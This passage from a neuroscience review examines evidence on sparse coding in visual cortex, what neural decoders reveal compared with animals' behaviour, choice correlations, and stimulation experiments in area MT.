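[1 − (Σ*rᵢ*)² / (*N* Σ*rᵢ*²)] / (1 − 1/*N*)

The index is 0 if all neurons respond equally and 1 if only one responds. It is 0.5 if the responses follow an exponential distribution, in which weak responses are common and stronger ones progressively rarer. The median index was 0.36 in Yoshida and Ohki's anaesthetised mice. By this measure the population was only moderately sparse, even though only 2.5% of its cells passed the test for responding to a typical image.

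The newest evidence from monkeys also shows that many cells are not sparse. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, recorded spikes from V1 and V4 while monkeys viewed thousands of natural images. They trained a neural network to predict each cell's responses, then used it to predict how the cell would respond to 1.2 million images. They called a cell non-sparse if its distribution of responses was less skewed than an exponential distribution, and found that 315 of 443 V1 cells and 168 of 205 V4 cells were non-sparse. Sparseness varied continuously across the cells. Those at the non-sparse end fired steadily even when the screen was grey, and natural images both raised and lowered their firing.

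Differences in method could explain some of the disagreement. Karantzas and colleagues inserted probes through the depth of the cortex, whereas Tang and colleagues imaged a single layer. Tang and colleagues also argue that electrodes give a biased sample of neurons, because it is hard to isolate the small, densely packed cells of the upper layers for hours at a time. But they had verified that their calcium indicator was accurate between 10 and 150 spikes per second, so their measurements of weaker firing are less certain. Both studies found that a typical image evokes few responses near a cell's maximum, but neither showed that the other cells are silent or uninformative.

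### Whether the cortex optimises sparseness

The main evidence for this claim is still the resemblance between learned basis functions and simple cells. Later models have extended the sparse coding approach. *Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation* (2025) describes a network of spiking neurons that learns a sparse code under more realistic biological constraints. *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (2026) applies the approach to the hues that people see as unmixed.

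Other methods produce similar filters, which weakens these successes as evidence that the cortex uses sparse coding. Olshausen and Field themselves listed several related algorithms that they thought could reach similar results. Independent component analysis, for example, is a family of methods that look for units whose activities are as statistically independent as possible. According to *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis*, such methods produce similar filters from natural images, but Dario Ringach found important differences between these filters and the receptive fields of simple cells in macaques. *Semantic and episodic memories in a predictive coding model of the neocortex* (2025) describes an earlier network based on predictive coding, in which higher layers predict the activity of lower ones and error units signal the difference. That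 network also developed receptive fields like those of simple cells, and it showed some of the same effects of the surrounding image as V1 neurons. Since several objectives lead to localised, oriented filters, finding such filters in V1 doesn't reveal which objective, if any, the cortex optimises.

The original model is also not a literal description of V1, because its coefficients can be negative, unlike firing rates. Patrik Hoyer proposed a version that allows no negative inputs or activities, and Beyeler and colleagues report that it matches V1 receptive fields more closely.

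Changing an animal's visual experience is a more demanding test of sparse coding. *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* reports that the theory accounts for the receptive fields of animals raised under several abnormal visual conditions. It also proposes raising animals on random displays in which a few pixels are far brighter or darker than the rest. Sparse coding predicts that these animals' V1 cells would come to respond best to something close to single pixels instead of edges.

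#### Development and anaesthesia

In *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex* (2009), Berkes, White and Fiser tested whether sparseness changes in the direction they expected from the theory. They argued that an absolute measure of sparseness is not very informative, because nobody knows how sparse an optimal code should be. But if the cortex learns a sparse code from experience, activity should become sparser as an animal grows up. Their simulation of sparse coding behaved this way.

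Berkes and colleagues found the opposite in ferrets. They recorded from V1 in 15 animals watching a film, at ages from eye opening, about 30 days after birth, to adulthood at 151 days. Three measures of sparseness all fell with age, with rank correlations between −0.65 and −0.79. Neurons' activity also became more interdependent, although one purpose of an efficient code is to reduce such dependencies.

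Their other test used anaesthesia. As the two-pixel example shows, a sparse code depends on competition between units. When Berkes and colleagues weakened the connections between units in their simulation, several units became active to account for the same part of an image, and sparseness fell. Other studies suggest that light isoflurane anaesthesia disrupts connections within the cortex but leaves its visual input mostly intact, so it should make V1 less sparse. In three rats, however, sparseness increased as the anaesthesia deepened.

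Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, replied that the theory does not require sparseness to rise during development. They simulated a network whose neurons inhibit one another and adjust their thresholds to maintain a target firing rate. When the network started with high thresholds and strong inhibition, it was initially sparser than its target, and its sparseness fell as it learned receptive fields like those in V1. When it started with lower thresholds and weaker inhibition, its sparseness rose, and it reached much the same final state. Sparseness could also rise or fall in Olshausen and Field's program, depending only on the size of the initial random basis functions. If these are small, an accurate reconstruction needs large coefficients, which the penalty suppresses, so few units are active at the start.

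This reply removes the contradiction, but it also means that no developmental trend can count in favour of sparse coding. *Adaptation of spontaneous activity in the developing visual cortex* notes that experiments have found either no evidence that efficient sparse coding emerges during development or evidence against it. The anaesthesia result needs a different answer, because it concerns a mature network. Anaesthesia may lower firing rates overall. If it reduces every cell's firing by a similar amount, the weaker responses disappear first, and the index rises without any increase in competition between the cells. The test also used only 39 recorded units.

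The optimal degree of sparseness may depend on what the animal is doing. Młynarski and Tkačik extended the standard model by letting feedback from later stages raise the thresholds of neurons irrelevant to the current task. This greatly reduced activity with little effect on task accuracy. If the cortex works like this, recordings from an animal with no task may show a different degree of sparseness than recordings from an animal that needs the information.

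#### Generalisation

Spanne and Jörntell (2015) argue in *Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain* that sparse codes have drawbacks as well as benefits. Their main concern is that sparse codes generalise poorly. What a downstream cell learns about one image doesn't carry over to another that activates separate neurons, as in the extreme case of mixed selectivity, where each situation has its own neuron. They also argue that the brain could get fast learning and a large memory without a very sparse code, for example through synapses that stay silent until they are needed.

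In Yoshida and Ohki's mouse recordings, only 5.4% of the cells that responded to one image also responded to another. In a typical recording of 560 cells, about 14 would respond to each image, so two images would share fewer than one cell on average. But these images were almost uncorrelated with each other, whereas Spanne and Jörntell's objection concerns images that an animal should treat alike, which may well share more cells. The objection is therefore about how sparse the code is and doesn't rule out sparse codes altogether.

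#### High-dimensional responses

The way responses vary across many images poses a different challenge. In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019), Stringer and colleagues recorded large populations of V1 neurons in awake mice viewing natural images. They used principal component analysis to divide the activity into independent directions, ordered by how much variance each explained, and found that the variance of the *n*th direction was proportional to 1/*n*.

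A code with no redundancy would spread variance evenly, so the first ten of 1,000 directions would hold 1% of it. Under the 1/*n* rule they hold 39%. Stringer and colleagues interpret the rule as a compromise between efficiency, which favours uncorrelated responses in many directions, and robustness, which favours correlated responses in fewer. If variance fell off more slowly than 1/*n*, tiny changes in an image could greatly change the response.

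More recent analyses disagree about the details. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) finds that the variance of later directions falls off faster than 1/*n*, so that mouse V1 has substantially fewer dimensions than Stringer and colleagues thought. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* (2026) reanalyses their data with another method and estimates about 150 dimensions, which it still describes as high. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports a steady power law in people over nearly four orders of magnitude. In *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025) question the explanation for the 1/*n* rule. They prove that population codes are more robust than Stringer and colleagues assumed, and derive the rule from a trade-off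 between energy use and coding efficiency.

These findings don't settle how sparse the responses are, because the number of dimensions describes how a population's activity varies over many images, whereas sparseness describes how many cells respond to one. A code in which each of 1,000 cells responds to a different one of 1,000 images is as sparse as possible, and a code in which every cell responds to every image by a random amount is dense, but both have about 1,000 dimensions. The 1/*n* rule is evidence against the idea that V1 removes all redundancy from its input, though Tatsukawa and Teramae's result suggests that the cortex could still be saving energy without doing so.

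### Whether later areas rely on the few active cells

Tang and colleagues describe the sparse activity they recorded as "necessary and sufficient" to discriminate images with high accuracy. To test this, they trained a decoder to identify which of the 2,250 images a monkey was viewing. Chance accuracy was 0.04%. They then set some of the responses to zero and retrained the decoder.

| Responses available to the decoder | Monkey A | Monkey B |
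|---|---|---|
| All | 54% | 38% |
| Only the strongest 0.5% for each image | 28% | 21% |
| All except the strongest 0.5% | About 27% | About 19% |

The strongest 0.5% of responses, from five or six cells, gave the decoder about half of its full accuracy. The other 99.5% also gave about half, so the strongest responses are necessary and sufficient for only part of the decoder's success. To reach 99% of its full accuracy, the decoder needed the strongest 40% of responses in one monkey and 30% in the other. Still, the most active cells carry far more information per cell. Without the strongest 5% of responses, accuracy fell almost to zero.

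Yoshida and Ohki instead had their decoder reconstruct the image itself. They added cells one at a time, starting with those that responded most strongly to the image. On average, the reconstruction was near its best after about 20 cells, and adding the remaining several hundred made it worse. They suggest that downstream neurons would do best to collect activity only from highly responsive cells.

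Extra cells can't reduce the information available, because an ideal decoder would give useless cells a weight of zero. The decline therefore reflects the weights that Yoshida and Ohki fitted to a limited number of noisy trials. The reconstructions were also rough, with a typical pixel correlation across recordings of 0.33 between the original image and the reconstruction from all cells. Tang and colleagues found that many weaker responses did help, perhaps because telling apart 2,250 images requires finer distinctions than reproducing the coarse layout of one.

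Both studies also gave their decoders help that a downstream neuron would not have. The cells that respond most strongly differ from image to image, and the experimenters selected them again for each one. Yoshida and Ohki also calculated the weights separately for each image, and decided which cells were responsive by averaging over at least 12 presentations. A downstream neuron has one set of synapses and must respond to a single presentation. It could favour strong responses only if something blocked weak signals on the way, and Tang and colleagues explicitly assume that this happens.

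Most importantly, neither experiment required the animals to use the images. Tang and colleagues' monkeys earned juice for keeping their eyes on a small spot, and Yoshida and Ohki's mice were anaesthetised or watching passively. "Necessary and sufficient" therefore describes what the experimenters' decoder needed, and the animals made no choices about the images to compare with its output. By Panzeri and colleagues' definition, neither result identifies a neural code for any task.

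The mouse recordings do show limits on what later areas could rely on. When the same image appeared repeatedly, the reconstructions from single presentations correlated strongly with their average (0.85), but the patterns of active cells correlated much less with theirs (0.40). Among cells with overlapping receptive fields, different ones responded on different presentations. Removing the best-responding cell reduced the quality of the reconstruction by only about 5%, and removing most others had no effect. A later area that depended on a few particular cells would often miss the image, so it would have to receive input from many cells even if only a few were active at a time.

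Comparing a decoder's accuracy with people's doesn't necessarily show whether the cortex uses a sparse code. In *Perceptual Decision Making "Through the Eyes" of a Large-Scale Neural Model*, Shi, Wielaard and colleagues (2013) simulated 4,096 V1 neurons responding to pictures of faces and cars with varying amounts of noise. They fitted one linear decoder that used as few inputs as possible and another that spread its weights over many. Both matched the accuracy of ten human volunteers on the same pictures. The sparse decoder was more efficient because it needed fewer inputs, but the volunteers' accuracy was equally consistent with the brain using either one.

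The non-sparse cells that Karantzas and colleagues studied give further reason for doubt. Many were excited by one visual feature and suppressed below their resting rate by another, such as a different texture or arrangement of contours. To test whether both mattered, the researchers measured how similar each of about 200,000 images was to the images that excited a V4 cell most and least. For non-sparse cells, the two similarities together accounted for 23% of the variation in predicted responses, and replacing either set of reference images with random ones made the predictions worse. For sparse cells, only similarity to the most exciting images mattered. A drop in a cell's firing can therefore carry specific information about an image, and a later area that used only the strongest responses would lose that information.

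## Whether behaviour follows what a decoder can extract

A decoder's output often doesn't match the subject's behaviour. A decoder may succeed on trials that the subject gets wrong, or detect differences far too small for the subject to report. It may also succeed only because the subject moves differently in each condition.

### Shapes that people miscategorised

For *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out in task performance*, the study of shapes mentioned earlier, Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007) scanned people while they sorted objects into three categories. In the lateral occipital complex (LOC), a later visual region that responds to objects, activity carried information about the category only when the person answered correctly. In retinotopic cortex, the early visual areas that preserve the layout of the image on the retina, activity carried this information whether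 or not the answer was correct. They concluded that the brain reads out only the LOC's patterns to perform the task.

Inattention probably doesn't explain the difference. If people had looked away on the trials they got wrong, there should have been less information in retinotopic cortex as well. But the result is weaker evidence that the brain ignores the patterns in retinotopic cortex. Suppose there are two categories, and an early area signals the right one on 95% of trials. A later area copies this signal but reverses it on 20% of trials, and the person reports whatever the later area signals. The person is then right on 77% of trials. The early area is right on 99% of the person's correct trials and 83% of the incorrect ones, even though it is the later area's only source of information. If an fMRI decoder could identify the early area's signal only 60% of the time, its accuracy would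 be 60% on correct trials and 57% on incorrect ones, a difference that an experiment could easily miss.

de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, likewise ask whether the patterns in retinotopic cortex play no role in recognising shapes or whether later areas transform them into something more useful. They also doubt that the result shows how the brain reads the LOC. The decoder combined signals from across the whole region, and it is unclear what part of the brain could do the same. The problem is clearer in V1, where fMRI decoders often use the whole area but a V2 cell receives input from only a small part of it. They also describe a patient, AG, who has lost vision in much of the visual field but whose retinotopic maps look normal. An experimenter might be able to work out from such maps where a stimulus was, even if the patient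 could not.

The answer also depends on which aspect of behaviour researchers compare with the activity. The link to correct answers appeared in LO, one part of the LOC, but not in pFs, another part. *Multivariate Patterns in Object-Selective Cortex Dissociate Perceptual and Physical Shape Similarity* reports that people's judgements of how similar two shapes looked matched activity in pFs but not in LO. That study used subtly different shapes, whereas Williams and colleagues used very distinct categories.

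### Mice that perform far worse than their neurons

Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021), in *High precision coding in visual cortex*, recorded up to 50,000 neurons at once in mice viewing striped patterns at different angles. They fitted linear decoders and measured the discrimination threshold, the difference in angle at which a decoder is right 75% of the time. The threshold was 0.35° in V1 and 0.37° in higher visual areas. In another laboratory's behavioural test, a mouse could only tell apart angles that differed by at least 29°. Stringer and colleagues conclude that the way later areas read the visual cortex, not noise in the visual cortex itself, limits the mice's perception.

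That conclusion requires ruling out several other explanations for a gap of this size. The higher areas' threshold makes it unlikely that the information never leaves V1. The recordings may also have used easier stimuli than the behavioural tests, so the researchers tried shorter, smaller and fainter patterns, some with added noise. The threshold rose from about 1.1° to at most 1.9° in these tests, which used fewer presentations per degree. It was only slightly higher when the mice sat still than when they ran. Sriram, Li and colleagues (2019), in *A Sparse Probabilistic Code Underlies the Limits of Behavioral Discrimination*, found that patterns at the limit of what mice can see evoke very sparse and unreliable responses in single V1 neurons, but that combining neurons quickly improves discrimination. Stimulus conditions therefore explain at most a small part of the gap.

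Poor motivation doesn't explain much either. A mouse that guessed on 40% of trials would have to be right on 92% of the rest to score 75% overall. If its perceptual noise follows a bell curve, guessing that often would only double its threshold. To raise the threshold eightyfold, the mouse would have to guess on almost half of all trials, and it could then barely score above 75% even for very different angles.

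Learning is harder to rule out. The most precise decoders had access to about 4,000 presentations of patterns between 43° and 47° all at once, whereas a mouse has to learn from one reward at a time. The researchers simulated a learner that adjusted its weights after each trial based only on whether its answer was right or wrong. It reached 81% on a task with angles within 2° of the boundary, compared with 85% for the best linear decoder. So an animal could in principle learn a good readout from rewards, but the simulated learner had a direct connection to every recorded neuron, which a cell in a mouse's brain would not have.

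Cruder learners, including one that used only the single most informative neuron and another that learned from one example of each category, came closer to real mice. On an easier task, with angles at least 10° apart, such learners scored between 65% and 90%, about as well as mice. Mice may therefore be limited partly by what they learn during an artificial task. This limit is still downstream of V1, but it doesn't show that the brain never uses the fine detail. The researchers suggest that mice may use it for computations whose results they cannot report in these tasks.

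Comparing neural activity and behaviour in the same animals avoids having to match one laboratory's recordings to another's behavioural tests. When Stringer and colleagues recorded from mice performing a discrimination task, variability in V1 did not explain variability in the animals' behaviour. Activity related to behaviour instead arose across a network of areas outside the sensory system.

### Noise that extra neurons cannot remove

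Alternatively, a large population may carry less information than its size suggests. Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2014) described a kind of shared noise that no decoder can remove, however many neurons it reads. Suppose that turning a pattern by one degree raises the average response of some cells and lowers that of others. If noise sometimes produces the same changes in the same cells, the activity looks the same as it would after a real turn. Such noise can begin in the eye and spread to many cortical neurons along the same route as the signal.

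*Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* sets out the mathematics. Let *f*′ be the list of changes in the neurons' average responses per degree, and let Σ₀ be the covariance of ordinary noise, which averages out in a large population. The total noise covariance is

Σ = Σ₀ + *ε f*′*f*′ᵀ

where *ε* is the variance of the noise that imitates the signal. Linear Fisher information, *I*, is the inverse of the variance of the best linear estimate of the angle. If *I*₀ is the information with ordinary noise alone, then

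*I* = *I*₀ / (1 + *εI*₀), or equivalently 1/*I* = 1/*I*₀ + *ε*

The variance of the estimate can therefore never fall below *ε*. Suppose each neuron adds 0.01 to *I*₀, and the imitating noise has a standard deviation of 1°:

| Neurons | Typical error with ordinary noise only | Typical error with both kinds of noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1° | 1.41° |
| 1,000 | 0.32° | 1.05° |
| 10,000 | 0.1° | 1.00° |

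Moreno-Bote and colleagues also proposed that no other kind of noise can limit information in this way. They proved this only for some patterns of noise, but the later paper proves it for samples of different sizes from one fixed population, which is what experimenters record from a brain.

Some shared noise does not limit the information, because a decoder with better weights can remove it. Stringer's group split their neurons into two halves and decoded each half separately, treating the neurons as independent. The two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.65. A linear decoder that took account of the correlations more than halved the error, from 2.3° to 1.0°. The threshold was still falling as the group added neurons and trials, and they extrapolated that it would level off at about 0.1°.

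Kafashan and colleagues, by contrast, found signs of information-limiting noise in their much smaller recordings from mouse V1. *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information* reports a limit on how much information V4 neurons provide for judging depth. In Janelia Research Campus' *Noisy solo neurons show consistency in groups* (2021), Marius Pachitariu, who co-led the larger mouse study, suspects that other studies found a closer match between neurons and behaviour because they recorded smaller populations.

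Both sides could be right about V1, and the explanation of the mice's behaviour would not change. A decoder threshold of 0.35° corresponds to an error with a standard deviation of about 0.5°, so the variance *ε* can be at most about 0.27 square degrees. Variance grows with the square of the threshold, so V1 noise would need nearly 7,000 times that variance to limit a mouse to a threshold of 29°, and no decoder could then have reached 0.35°.

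### Choice correlations

Comparing a whole population with an animal's performance requires recording much of that population at once, but a test based on choice correlations needs only one neuron at a time. The experimenter repeats the same stimulus and correlates the neuron's fluctuations with the animal's estimates of the stimulus. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* (Yang, Walker and colleagues, 2021) sets out what these correlations should be if the animal makes the best possible linear use of its neurons. Unlike intersection information, choice correlations exclude changes in the stimulus by design.

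The derivation is short. The best linear estimate has the weights *w* = Σ⁻¹*f*′/*I*, and its variance is 1/*I*. Its covariance with the response of neuron *k* is *f*′ₖ/*I*, where *f*′ₖ is the change in that neuron's average response per degree. Dividing by the standard deviations of the neuron (σₖ) and of the estimate (1/√*I*) gives the correlation:

*Cₖ* = (*f*′ₖ/σₖ) / √*I*

The numerator is the neuron's sensitivity and the denominator is the animal's. Thresholds are inversely proportional to sensitivity, so under optimal readout

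choice correlation = animal's threshold / neuron's threshold

If an animal reads its neurons optimally and can detect a difference of 2°, a neuron that can detect a difference of 10° on its own should have a choice correlation of 0.2. More informative neurons should be more strongly related to the choice, and no neuron can be more sensitive than the animal. A mouse with a V1 threshold of 0.35° and a behavioural threshold of 29° therefore cannot be reading V1 optimally for that task.

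The earlier two-neuron population shows what departures from the prediction can mean. The average responses to stimuli A and B differ by 2 in the first neuron and by 1 in the second, and each neuron's noise has a variance of 1. The table gives each neuron's correlation with the sum the animal bases its choice on, followed by the correlation predicted from the animal's performance.

| Correlation between the neurons' noise | Weights the animal uses | First neuron: actual (predicted) | Second neuron: actual (predicted) |
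|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 0.89 (0.89) | 0.45 (0.45) |
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 (1) | 0 (0.5) |
| 0.8 | (2, −1) | 0.89 (0.89) | 0.45 (0.45) |
| 0.8 | (1, 0) | 1 (1) | 0.8 (0.5) |
| 0.5 | (1, 0) | 1 (1) | 0.5 (0.5) |

In the second row, the second neuron falls short of the prediction because the animal ignores useful information in it. In the fourth, it exceeds the prediction because the animal fails to cancel noise that the neurons share. In the other three rows, the readout is the best possible and the prediction holds, even though the second neuron's weight is positive in the first row, negative in the third and zero in the fifth. The test can therefore show that an animal uses the available information well without showing which neurons it reads.

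To infer the weights from choice correlations, an experimenter would need to know how noise is correlated across all the relevant neurons. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* explains that current recordings are not sufficient to measure this.

Information-limiting noise also complicates the test, because it affects almost any sensible readout in the same way. Yang and colleagues show that the choice correlations of an imperfect readout are roughly *α* times the optimal ones, plus a term that depends on the imperfection, where *α* is the share of the variance in the animal's estimates that comes from information-limiting noise. If *α* is close to 1, many different sets of weights pass the test. For V1 and the mouse's behaviour, *α* would be less than 0.001, which fits the finding that variability in V1 did not explain variability in the animals' choices.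 Recordings from the vestibular system, which senses balance and motion, are consistent with near-optimal readout.

The prediction also assumes that activity flows in one direction, from stimulus to neurons to choice. If a developing decision sends feedback to the sensory cortex, activity there will fluctuate with the choice even if the animal doesn't use that activity to decide. Liu, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) report in *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex* that neurons' responses carry more overlapping information after an animal has learned a task. They contrast this result with the classic view of perception, in which feedback only fine-tunes a largely one-way process. If learned feedback makes many neurons fluctuate together along the direction that matters for the task, an experimenter could mistake the shared fluctuation for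 noise from the eye.

### Codes that a weighted sum misses

A neuron can have a choice correlation of zero and still be essential to the choice. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model neuron whose response to an edge at its preferred orientation is strongly positive if the edge is bright on one side and strongly negative if it is bright on the other. If both kinds of edge are equally common, the average response is zero at every orientation, but the square of the response is largest at the preferred one. A brain could recover the orientation by squaring the responses, but not by adding them up.

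They therefore apply the same prediction to any function *R* of the activity, such as the square of one neuron's response or the product of two. If the readout is optimal, the correlation between *R* and the animal's estimate should equal the sensitivity of *R* divided by the animal's sensitivity. The experimenter doesn't need to know exactly which functions the brain computes, as long as combinations of the tested functions can approximate them.

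They tested this on V1 recordings from two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw a grating and judged whether its orientation came from a narrow or a wide range. An orientation far from the average in either direction suggests the wide range, so a good solution involves squaring the deviation. The measured choice correlations closely followed the predicted ones. The correlation between measured and predicted values was 0.53 in one monkey and 0.72 in the other for products of two neurons' responses, and 0.65 and 0.83 for squares. The researchers conclude that the monkeys' readout was close to optimal.

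The relationship remained when they shuffled the neurons' internal noise, but almost disappeared for squares and products when they shuffled the variation caused by the changing orientation of the gratings. The orientation on each trial affected both V1 and the monkey's choice, so the result is good evidence that the monkeys used orientation sensibly, but weaker evidence that later areas used these particular V1 responses to do so.

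### What V2 receives from V1

V1 doesn't send signals directly to the areas that produce a choice, so behaviour is an indirect test of how the brain uses V1 activity. De-Wit and colleagues recommend also testing which aspects of activity in one area predict activity in the next. Semedo and colleagues (2019) did this in *Cortical areas interact through a communication subspace*. They recorded V1 and V2 neurons at the same time in anaesthetised macaques, subtracted each neuron's average response to the stimulus, and used the remaining fluctuations in V1 to predict those in V2.

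They wrote the prediction as

*Y* ≈ *XB*

where *X* holds the fluctuations of the V1 neurons, *Y* holds those of the V2 neurons, and *B* is a table of weights. They then limited the rank of *B*, which is the number of independent weighted sums of V1 activity that it can pass on. A few such sums predicted V2 about as well as an unrestricted table did. Predicting the fluctuations of a separate group of V1 neurons took more. The V1 patterns that best predicted V2 were also not the ones that fluctuated most. Semedo and colleagues call the set of V1 patterns that V2 follows a communication subspace.

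Suppose two V1 neurons have firing rates *r₁* and *r₂*, and one V2 cell receives *r₁* + *r₂* while another receives 2*r₁* + 2*r₂*. Both inputs depend only on the sum *r₁* + *r₂*. If the colour of a stimulus raises *r₁* by 3 and lowers *r₂* by 3, an experimenter can decode colour from V1, but neither V2 cell's input changes. If *r₁* changes alone, both inputs change. Whether V2 "uses" the first neuron therefore depends on the direction in which the population's activity changes.

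This is one way information could be decodable in one area but unavailable to the next. But the measurements were correlations, so they may partly reflect feedback or shared input. The animals were also under anaesthesia, and attention or a task might change which patterns V2 follows. Information that V1 does not pass to V2 may still reach other areas.

### Decoding across the whole brain

The International Brain Laboratory has measured how widely task variables can be decoded across 279 brain areas, using recordings by 12 laboratories from 139 mice (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025, *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*). A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre for a drop of water. The patch appeared on one side 80% of the time for a block of trials, then the favoured side switched without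 warning. On some trials the patch was invisible, so the mouse could rely only on what it expected.

| Variable | Areas where linear decoding succeeded |
|---|---|
| Whether the mouse was rewarded | Nearly all |
| Speed of the wheel | 163 of 201 |
| Expected side, before the patch appeared | 73 of 242 |
| Side of the patch | 40 of 201 |

In most areas, the activity of more than half of the neurons also correlated with at least one movement that the researchers tracked on video. Even the reward signal may mostly reflect licking, since the mice licked when they received water.

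Meshulam and colleagues warn that their decoders did not separate variables that tend to occur together. In a block where the patch is usually on the right, a decoder that detected only the mouse's expectation could predict the patch's side with up to 80% accuracy. A stricter analysis compared trials that differed in one variable while the others stayed the same. In this analysis, only 0.5% of neurons responded differently depending on the patch's side, and 4% depending on the mouse's upcoming choice. The 0.5% figure may be low partly because the patch often fell outside the part of the visual field that affected a neuron.

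A companion study, *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (Findling, Hubert and colleagues, 2025), reports that at least 20% to 30% of brain areas encode the mouse's expectation, including early visual areas and motor areas. The share was 30% in the electrode recordings without a correction for testing many areas, and 24% when they were combined with calcium imaging and a strict correction was applied.

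Findling and colleagues found that when the patch was invisible, mice were more likely to choose the side that the decoder indicated. The mice also did worse after an error than after a correct choice, apparently because they based their expectations on their own recent choices rather than on where the patch had been. An ideal observer would not show this pattern. The researchers trained their decoders to predict the ideal observer's expectation, yet choices simulated from the decoders' output showed the same drop after errors. This is better evidence of a link to behaviour than decoding accuracy alone, because the training target did not include that drop. It doesn't show which of the many areas the mouse relied on.

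### Movement as a confound

A mouse that expects the patch on the right might lean or look that way, so neural activity that reflects only its posture or gaze could still predict its expectation. Findling and colleagues could decode the expectation from video of the animals in 65 of 171 sessions. They subtracted what the video predicted and tried to decode the remainder from neural activity. Areas where activity predicted the full expectation well also predicted the remainder well, with a correlation of 0.89 between the two scores. A similar test with eye position gave a correlation of 0.8 for early visual areas. The measured movements therefore don't fully explain the signal.

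*Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas* (Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues, 2025) examined the problem in recordings of more than 50,000 neurons. Mice heard tones that told them to lick left or right, but had to wait 1.2 seconds before licking. The researchers trained a decoder to predict the choice from video alone. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.51 before the tones and 0.66 while the mouse was listening or waiting, when no licking was allowed. Some mice moved a paw or their jaw more before one choice than before the other, and others showed no useful sign of their choice.

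To separate the choice from these movements, Wang and colleagues looked at trials on which the mouse licked correctly to one side after video of its movements had predicted the other. On these trials, a neuron related to the choice should fire as it usually does before a lick to the chosen side, while one related to movement should fire as it does before a lick to the predicted side. They found both kinds of neuron intermingled in every region. In the anterolateral motor cortex, an area involved in planning licks, neurons related to the choice were 4.8 times as common as those related to movement. In the medulla, which helps control the face and mouth muscles, the ratio was only 1.2. An experimenter could decode the coming choice from either region, but in the medulla much more of the decoder's success might come from movements the mouse was already making.

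Activity in the anterolateral motor cortex best matched movements about 9 milliseconds later, on average, while activity in the somatosensory cortex best matched movements about 13 milliseconds earlier. This timing suggests that the motor area partly drives movement and the somatosensory area partly responds to it, though the researchers say experimental manipulations are needed to confirm this.

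How well researchers can remove the effect of movement depends on how they describe the movement. Wang and colleagues first predicted neural activity from the positions of the nose, tongue and jaw. Neural networks given the raw video explained about four times as much of the variation in activity. Findling and colleagues tracked more body parts, as well as whisker movement and licking, but they also chose their features in advance. Some of the expectation they decoded after subtracting the activity predicted from video could therefore still come from movements those features missed.

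## What stimulating and silencing neurons can establish

Recordings alone cannot rule out that an unrecorded signal drives both the neurons and the choice, but changing the activity directly can. Jazayeri and Afraz (2017), in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, attribute this advantage to randomisation. If an experimenter picks each stimulus at random, any difference in activity between stimuli can be attributed to the stimulus. The link from activity to choice is still a correlation, because the experimenter did not randomise the activity. If the experimenter instead stimulates a group of neurons on randomly chosen trials, nothing upstream of those neurons can explain a difference in choices between trials with and without stimulation. If an area only receives a copy of the relevant signal and no other part of the brain uses its output, stimulating it would not change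 the animal's choices.

### Stimulating direction columns in MT

The classic example is an experiment by Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990) on area MT, where cells that respond most to the same direction of motion are grouped in columns. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes it alongside related work. A monkey watched a patch of moving dots while keeping its eyes on a fixed point. Some of the dots moved together in one of two opposite directions, and the rest moved at random. The monkey then reported the direction by looking at one of two lights.

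The researchers placed an electrode where the cells' preferred direction stayed constant over at least 150 micrometres and showed the dots in the part of the visual field those cells respond to. On a random half of trials, they passed a weak pulsed current (10 microamps) while the dots were visible. Such a current directly excites cells within about 85 micrometres, roughly the size of a column.

Stimulation had a significant effect at 30 of 62 sites in three monkeys, and at 29 of those 30 it pushed choices towards the cells' preferred direction. The size of the effect is expressed as the percentage of extra correlated dots that would have changed the monkey's choices by the same amount, which was 7.7% at one example site and 20.1% at another. Suppose a monkey needs 10% correlated dots to be right 82% of the time, and its choices follow a logistic curve. When the dots move entirely at random,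 it normally picks each direction half the time. A shift of 7.7% would raise the share of choices for the preferred direction to 76%, and 20.1% would raise it to 95%.

Choices followed the stimulated cells' preferred direction even though the position of the lights varied widely between sites, which suggests that the current changed the monkey's judgement rather than simply moving its eyes. Stimulating two sites only 250 micrometres apart, with opposite preferred directions, biased choices in opposite directions. Stimulation had little or no effect when the dots appeared in a part of the visual field that the stimulated cells did not cover.

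Damaging MT provides weaker evidence than stimulating it about what its activity signals. Newsome and colleagues report that small chemical lesions raised the monkeys' motion thresholds three- to eightfold on the affected side of the visual field, without affecting the other side or performance on an orientation test. But the lesions could have had this effect even if MT only supplied a general drive that another area needed to judge motion. The stimulation result counts against that explanation, because the direction of the bias depended on what the stimulated cells normally signal.

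### Silencing MT and LIP

An area's activity can closely track a decision even if the animal doesn't need that area to decide. *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016) compared MT with the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a parietal region with cells that fire before eye movements to particular places. Two monkeys judged the direction of motion and reported it by looking at one of two targets. In LIP, firing gradually rose or fell during the motion, and changed faster when the motion was stronger, as it would if the cells added up evidence from MT until the monkey decided.

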